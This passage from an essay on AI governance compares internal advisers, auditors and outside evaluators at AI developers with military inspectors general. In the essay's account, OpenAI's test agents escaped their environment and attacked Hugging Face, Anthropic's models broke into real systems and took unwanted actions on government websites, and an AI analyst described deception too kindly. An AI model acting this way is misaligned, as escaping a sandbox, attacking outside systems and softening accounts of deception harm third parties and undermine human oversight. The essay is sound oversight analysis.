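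Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. A company would rather describe a team's break-up as routine, and people who resign in frustration may blame the structure for an argument they lost. Google and OpenAI both gave closeness to the work as their reason, which has some merit, since NASA's safety staff had suffered from being too far from it. Those staff also suffered from having no money of their own, a problem close to Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI's executives could dissolve all three teams, whereas the president could not dissolve a statutory IG's office by reorganising a department, because Congress created it by law.

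### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also invited two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

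OpenAI set the period the three investigators could examine, which ended on 13 July, and the inquiry answered seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agreement did not let the investigators assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Those are the questions that bear on management. A directing authority can narrow a command IG's investigation in the same way.

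Within those limits, OpenAI was helpful. It had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR could not compel any of this, though an auditor with a subpoena might have received only what the subpoena listed.

OpenAI received the findings first, in private reports, and could remove non-public information from the public report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version. METR disclosed this cut and paraphrased some of the omitted passages. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

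METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. To its credit, it also disclosed in a footnote that its investigators knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and that this affected "judgment calls" about drafting and redaction. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but an overseer who needs another invitation is in much the same position as an IG who needs a good evaluation.

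Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could withhold access next time if it disliked the result. The same reader suggested the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another objected that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity. There were so many records that the investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's models, including one that had played a small part in the attack, to read them. METR itself had noticed an AI analyst describing a deceptive act too kindly.

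Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report. OpenAI had drawn on METR's work and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see the company's report beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The outside review therefore covered the agents, but OpenAI and advisers it had chosen reviewed the company itself.

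### Anthropic's inquiry into its own models

Six weeks later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, an inquiry it had carried out itself. It describes cases in which Anthropic's models did things they should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government. Before publishing, the company briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

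Anthropic found the problem, judged its own conduct and decided how much to disclose. It considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. That may well be right, and a company that wanted to hide embarrassing behaviour would not have published at all. But the people affected had to wait for the company to notice. The Philadelphia police, who had received one of the unwanted submissions, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

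The earlier break-ins are better evidence of what an outside reader adds. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. According to SecurityWeek, the search missed a batch of records, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic might have found the batch anyway, but it did so while preparing for outside review, before METR had asked about it.

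The two inquiries differ more in whether an outsider could have challenged the company's account than in how candid they were. METR had seen enough to contradict OpenAI if it had described the agents' behaviour wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable role in the October inquiry, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement of what was minor.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

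Within a week, Anthropic moved towards closing that gap. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company reasoned that it could not make all its safety evidence public, because some would help criminals or competitors, so a trusted outsider should see the evidence and report conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with desks and company equipment.

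METR's publications before and after the change show the effect of wider access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. On 5 November METR published two assessments based on much wider access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

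That disagreement matters because the threshold is meant to mark when the company should start worrying. The disagreement also counts against the fear that evaluators who share an office with a developer will simply repeat the developer's view.

In the other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had a right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it did so. The public now has a better-informed judgement than in October but less chance to check it. Classification had the same effect on the CIA IG's review. More access will probably keep having this effect, because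 the more secrets an evaluator sees, the more the company will want removed.

In September, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejected the whole idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down the audit. METR's November disagreement answers part of this criticism, since it showed that METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, but it does not answer the point about revocation. Trust and access have so far grown together at Anthropic, and nobody knows what would happen to that access after a report that the company strongly disliked.

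### What outside rules would add

The European Union already asks developers to separate some of these roles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs:

- Senior managers own the risks that their work creates.
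- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or product development.
- A board committee or other independent body oversees management.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the overseers that the system works.

The second job is an adviser's and the fourth is an auditor's. Under the code, the company should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. How much difference this makes depends on whom a company picks. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight for EU purposes. Those directors have a legal duty to the regulator, which Altman's own advisers do not, but other parts of OpenAI build the models, mostly in San Francisco, so the directors may be responsible for work they see little of.

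In the United States, most outside checks are still voluntary. Several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would put evaluators inside every leading developer and let the government block risky training.

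A law of that kind would answer Gyges's strongest objection, because a company could no longer make the evaluators leave. But it would also favor companies that already host evaluators, which would find it much easier to satisfy than new competitors would. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". That objection has some merit, though a requirement that applied only to developers of the most capable models would exempt most small companies.

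Someone would also have to define a proper audit. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026, to work on this, though it does not plan to audit companies itself. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is limited outside testing, which is roughly what developers have allowed so far, and the highest is checks strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. With such a scale, readers could quickly see that METR's August inquiry and its work inside Anthropic were very different, although both are called "independent".

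American legislators have been more willing to require disclosure than inspection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025 and now in force, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. An earlier draft would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

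Two federal bills would do more. The VET AI Act would have the government write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. A Senate committee approved it in 2024, it lapsed with that Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

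## Can one organisation have both an adviser and an auditor?

The US Defense Department has had both an adviser and an auditor since 1982, when Congress gave it a statutory IG alongside the services' military IGs. Richard Trefry, then the Army's Inspector General, recalls in the foreword to *The Inspector General Handbook* (Schmitz, 2013) that the services objected to the new office.

By 2005 the statutory IG had about 1,300 staff and oversaw another 60,000 to 80,000 people, mostly auditors, inspectors and investigators elsewhere in the department. The law requires it to avoid duplicating their work. With so few staff of its own, it has to leave most cases to others and needs a rule for choosing which to take.

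### Which cases leave the commander's hands

Suppose an Air Force sergeant tells an IG that her squadron is faking its maintenance records, and then receives a poor evaluation. If she complains that the evaluation was a reprisal, the office that receives her complaint must notify the Pentagon's statutory IG, generally within 30 days, according to GAO. The statutory IG, not her commander, then decides whether to take the case itself.

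A military IG who takes the case must work outside the immediate chain of command of both the sergeant and the person she accuses, or at least one level above her organisation. The statutory IG then reviews the finished investigation and can ask for more detail before approving it. The case stays open until the review ends.

Complaints against senior officials follow a similar path. If the statutory IG does not take a complaint, specialists at the service's headquarters investigate it. The service must report any punishment to the statutory IG within five working days.

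Most other complaints, such as those about unfair duty rosters, stay with the commander's own IG. Staff seem to understand the difference. The Army office whose staff assumed that the commander would handle any investigation told GAO that cases involving reprisal or senior officials were exceptions.

In 2022 GAO also judged the offices' procedures for reprisal cases adequate, and thought the extra review added assurance. It examined whether the offices had sound procedures and followed them, which is easier to establish than whether they reached the right answers. GAO had earlier called for improvements to the military reprisal programme in 2012 and for closer oversight of the services' investigations in 2015.

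### Australia's independent military inspector

Australia put a military IG outside the chain of command. In 2001 an inquiry into military justice, prompted by bullying in one infantry battalion, proposed an Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), according to IGADF's *Twenty-Year Review of the Office of the Inspector-General* (2025). The office opened in 2003 and was established in law in 2005, according to APO, an online library of policy research.

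The Minister for Defence appoints the Inspector-General, who can start inquiries without a commander's permission. The Australian Department of Defence's *IGADF Own-Initiative Inquiry Report* describes one such inquiry, which began in July 2021 and examined how the military justice system handled sexual misconduct. By December the office had produced 22 findings and 13 recommendations.

Critics still think the office is too close to the military. IGADF records that the Inspector-General, the head of the armed forces and the department's top civil servant jointly appointed Duncan Kerr, a former judge, to review the office for its twentieth anniversary. The office was supposed to be independent of the last two, yet they helped choose its reviewer. Kerr still criticised the office and made 47 recommendations. In a briefing, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) acknowledges that the office's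 current structure "challenges the perception of independence". Ransley, a journalist at The Nightly, reported that the review recommended separating the office from a command structure it was widely seen as "umbilically linked" to.

A former assistant to the Inspector-General had told Kerr the opposite. In observations that the Australian Department of Defence released as *The IGADF Twenty-Year Review* (2025), the assistant called the office "robustly independent" and reported seeing no interference from commanders. Both views could be accurate. But a soldier deciding whether to complain cannot see inside the office, so a poor reputation could deter complaints even if the inspector is honest.

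An Australian royal commission on suicides among soldiers and veterans recommended that future Inspectors-General be people who had never served in uniform. According to the Department of Defence, the government agreed in December 2024, at least in principle, to 104 of the commission's recommendations, but AAP reported that it only "noted" this one. A lifelong civilian would have fewer old friends to protect, but would also find it harder to tell ordinary military habits from suspicious ones.

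The commission had used its legal powers to obtain Kerr's review. It explained in its *Statement from the Royal Commission* that it had then published a redacted copy by mistake, and had taken it down because the government had not yet released the review.

The office is also less independent of the government than of commanders. The Nightly reported that the government had instructed the office to investigate commanders' abuse of the military justice system. The office finished that inquiry in May 2026 (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

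Independent oversight did not guarantee that senior commanders learned the truth. IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026) examined why they had not learned earlier of alleged serious misconduct by special forces in Afghanistan. It found that the checks within Special Operations Command, particularly the Special Air Service Regiment, had become "depleted and largely unreliable". Misleading reports had given higher command "a false level of assurance" for a long time. The inquiry was itself limited because it could not interview witnesses whom criminal investigators might need.

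Australia had a statutory IG for most of the Afghanistan campaign, but neither the IG nor higher command could rely on units' reports about themselves. The Pentagon's arrangement has the same weakness whenever the statutory IG reads a military IG's file without checking the evidence. An AI developer's auditor would need to see some of the original test records, the equivalent of the CIA's interrogation tapes, as well as the adviser's summaries.

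### One inspector with two masters

Joseph Schmitz, the Pentagon's statutory IG from 2002 to 2005, thought one person could be both adviser and auditor. In his handbook, he calls the IG an "independent extension of the eyes, ears, and conscience" of the commander, and adds "(and of Congress)" in the title of one chapter. Under what he describes as "tethered independence", an IG investigates freely but reports to the head of the organisation first and to Congress second. The leader therefore hears bad news early enough to act on it, and knows that Congress will hear it too.

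Schmitz attended Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's weekly staff meetings. At one, he explained to the department's other senior officials how his office would investigate them. An auditor who stayed away from such meetings might never learn what those officials were planning. In his foreword, Trefry put even more weight on the IG's relationship with the leader. He thought an IG should first be the leader's confidant and then the organisation's best teacher, and he regretted that the 1978 Act had turned inspectors into "cops".

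One objection to combining the two roles is divided loyalty. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes today's IGs as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their legal independence. An IG might soften a report to Congress to stay in the leader's meetings, or make it harsher to win Congress's support.

Schmitz's experience with his lawyers lends the objection some support. Under a 1984 agreement, the Pentagon's General Counsel supplied the IG's lawyers and evaluated their performance. Before Schmitz arrived, staff in the IG's office had doctored audit papers to get through a review by other auditors. The acting IG stepped aside from the case, and the senior lawyer on loan decided not to refer it to criminal investigators, although by law that decision belonged to the IG.

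Relations got worse after Schmitz took over. He cancelled bonuses for his senior executives, but the General Counsel gave the lawyer one without asking Schmitz. The lawyer also researched whether the IG could ever become acting Secretary, and refused to tell Schmitz who had requested the research. Schmitz eventually ended the agreement. This is Schmitz's account, but Congress later required every IG to use a lawyer who reports to an IG.

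Schmitz thus concluded that a lawyer could not serve both the IG and the General Counsel, although he believed that an IG could serve both the Secretary and Congress. One difference is that the law publicly specifies whom the IG must inform and in what order, whereas Schmitz did not know whom his lawyer was working for. A published reporting order makes it easier to serve two superiors, but it does not help when the leader is the suspect, because reporting to the leader first warns them.

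### Internal audit for AI developers

Most proposals for AI developers divide advising and auditing between two teams. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, made an early case for this in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). He proposed an audit team that would report to the board, preferably to its audit committee, and have no other role. The chief executive could not interfere with its work.

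In Schuett's account, a risk officer would tell the board how dangerous an AI model was, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that assessment. The auditors would not usually assess the model's dangers themselves, but they might repeat a risk calculation, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone noticed. If someone refused them access to a document or a meeting, they would tell the board. Schuett describes internal auditors as the board's "eyes and ears", the phrase the Army uses for a commander's IG.

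The team would also give whistleblowers someone to talk to. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor outside the lead's control could take the matter to the board without revealing secrets outside the company.

Schuett would start with a chief auditor and two full-time staff, and grow the team to between three and five over two years. That is cheap for a large AI developer, but few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and Schuett doubts that any candidate would have every quality the job needs. The larger drawback is that a release could be delayed by weeks or months if auditors found a flaw in a risk assessment and the company had to repeat it.

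In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86% agreed that AI companies should have an internal audit team. The survey measured opinion, and Schuett concedes that the evidence on results comes from other industries, where researchers have linked internal audit to better fraud prevention and financial performance. Those findings don't show that internal audit prevents catastrophes, and the banks that Congress required to appoint risk officers did not clearly become safer.

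*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices, starting with what to audit. Auditors can check the model itself, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities is valid. They can also check the systems around it, such as the security that stops thieves from copying the model, or check who makes decisions and whether that person has the right information.

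Checking the model gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, delays releases and goes out of date fastest. Checking decisions needs the fewest resources and stays valid longest, but it can miss what is happening in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but still failed to fix a known software flaw, which hackers exploited in 2017.

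The next choice is who does the auditing. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their own company too kindly. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief auditor on staff who can bring in specialists. This arrangement needs careful management, because the auditor and the specialists may each think the other is responsible for following up a finding. Gomez and colleagues also warn against letting safety staff audit precautions they recently helped design.

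Timing is a harder problem. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI developers have been releasing major models about every 110 days, so three might come out between audits. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their own work. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, between a third and a half of the time between releases. Software can check some things continuously, such as who has opened a restricted file, but someone has to check the software.

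Auditors also need information that the company has good reasons to guard. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four kinds: organisation charts and policies, written procedures, evidence of what staff actually do, and technical material such as test logs or the model itself. Without the last two, auditors can confirm that the company has documented a precaution but cannot tell whether it works. The company can reduce the risk of theft by limiting how much auditors see and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read some of its models' private reasoning. If the company refuses access, auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

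### Protecting the adviser

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposes strengthening a company's existing safety team. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses OpenAI as its main example. At the time, OpenAI's leadership chose the members of its Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and membership changed every year. The board relied on that group for the facts it needed to challenge the chief executive.

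Caputo proposed three protections for the safety team, modelled on government bodies such as the Federal Reserve. Members would be protected from dismissal, and the board would have to ratify their appointments. The company would also set aside funding for the team that did not depend on company growth, so that members could stand up to the chief executive without risking their salaries.

Each protection has a drawback. A company could find it hard to replace someone who was honest but incompetent, or whose skills were out of date after two new generations of models. Ratification works only if the directors know enough to reject a weak candidate. A separate fund might also shrink relative to training. Gomez and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, a fixed allocation of computing power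 would be between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth as large, relative to training, as it was at the start.

Caputo accepts that independent teams would slow decisions and take resources from useful products, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. The proposal also cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within days he was back and most of the directors were on their way out. Formal protection for independent teams does little if the people enforcing it can lose their own positions.

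OpenAI's safety staff advise its executives, who must be willing to confide in them. Making the staff hard to dismiss would give them some of an auditor's independence, but executives might then tell them less, a possibility Caputo does not discuss. Schuett's proposal avoids this problem by leaving the risk officer with management and giving independence to someone else.

### Two weeks before release

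An invented case shows how these arrangements might work under pressure. An AI developer plans to release a model in 14 days. It has given the model 40 tasks to test whether it can break into a company's network, and the model failed nearly all of them. A safety researcher then notices that the testers allowed 30 minutes for each task, although the developer's published plan had promised eight hours. The researcher repeats three of the failed tasks overnight with the full time, and the model completes two.

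A full repeat would take nine days, so it must start by day 5 to finish before the release.

**If the company has only an adviser**, the researcher tells the head of the safety team on day 1, who tells the chief executive privately on day 2. A careful chief executive orders the repeat at once. The results arrive on day 11, which leaves three days to postpone the release if they are bad.

A less careful chief executive decides that the first test was good enough. The board then reads that the model passed. Its directors could delay the release, but they do not know of any reason to. The researcher can drop the matter or go to the directors without permission. Going to the directors is risky because the head of the safety team controls the researcher's next assignment and may be embarrassed that the team missed the error.

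**If the company has only an auditor**, the safety team answers to the board and the product group runs the tests. The head of the safety team opens a review on day 1 without asking anyone, and tells the board and the chief executive the same day. The testers face an investigation, so they consult the company's lawyers before handing over the set-up for the other 37 tasks. It arrives on day 6, and the repeat cannot finish until day 15.

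The auditor can still tell the board that the original result is worthless, but the directors must decide whether three tasks are enough evidence to delay an expensive release. The chief executive cannot dismiss the researcher, but the testers may become less willing to answer the researcher's questions, which would make the next error harder to find.

If the company has both, the safety team advises the chief executive and a small audit team answers to the board. A company rule requires staff to record any departure from a promised test in a log that the auditors can read. The researcher records the error on day 1, and the chief executive hears about it on day 2. A full review would take weeks, so the auditors check only whether a valid result will exist before the release. If nobody has started repeating the test by day 5, the auditors tell the board that day. If the repeat has started,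 the board and the chief executive both receive the results on day 11.

| | Adviser only | Auditor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive learns of the error | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| Board learns of it | Perhaps never | Day 1 | Day 5, or day 11 with the results |
| Earliest full results | Day 11 | Day 15 | Day 11 |
| Who can delay the release in practice | Chief executive | Board or chief executive | Board or chief executive |
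| Researcher's main risk | Punishment by superiors | Uncooperative colleagues | Quiet punishment, with a record to use as evidence |

The auditor looks slow here partly because the testers are assumed not to hand over the set-up on day 1. If they did, the repeat would finish on day 10, sooner than under either of the other arrangements. Most of the adviser's advantage would disappear if the testers trusted the auditor or had to hand over such material automatically.

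Having both teams also creates a new risk that the auditors won't see the error and the chief executive will take their silence as approval. This could happen if the head of the safety team asks the researcher to keep the error out of the log until the team is certain. The researcher therefore needs a right to go straight to the auditors, as the sergeant can go straight to an IG. The company also has to pay two teams that each understand the test well enough to know that 30 minutes was too short.

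### What may the adviser tell the auditor?

Having both teams works only if the chief executive keeps confiding in the adviser. If the teams shared no information, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of two boards, that would protect what the chief executive says in confidence, but it could also leave a danger the adviser knows about unreported.

In the earlier disclosure example, the chief executive would stop confiding in the adviser if the adviser told a fully powerful auditor about more than 40% of the dangers the chief executive refused to fix. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but the example suggests that the adviser should pass on only a few serious matters.

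The Pentagon's rule for reprisal complaints offers one way to set that limit, because it defines the cases that must go to the statutory IG before anyone complains. A commander can discuss a failing supply system with a command IG without wondering whether the IG will treat it as a reprisal case. An AI developer could similarly publish a short list of matters that its adviser must report:

- a serious danger that the chief executive has decided not to fix before release
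- a broken public commitment or a likely breach of the law
- punishment of someone who raised a concern

The adviser would tell the chief executive before reporting the first two, as Schmitz recommended for IGs, but with a deadline of a day or two. Reports of punishment should go directly to the auditor, since the chief executive may be responsible. Everything else the chief executive said in confidence would stay with the adviser, including doubts, guesses and plans the company later abandoned.

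Test results and logs should reach the auditor without passing through the adviser. In the invented case, the auditors learn about the 30-minute limit from the log and never need to know what the chief executive said about it. Direct access also prevents an executive from hiding an awkward result by mentioning it to the adviser and then claiming that it is confidential. Legal privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the facts themselves, and the company could adopt the same rule.

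The auditor would also need to examine the adviser's written assessments to check whether the safety team does its job well. That could make the adviser more cautious on paper and more frank in conversation, leaving the auditor with documents that omit the real argument. One remedy is to require the adviser to record each final recommendation and the chief executive's answer, but not the discussion that led to them. The auditor could then see, for example, that the adviser had asked for a delay and the chief executive had refused, but not which other options they had considered.
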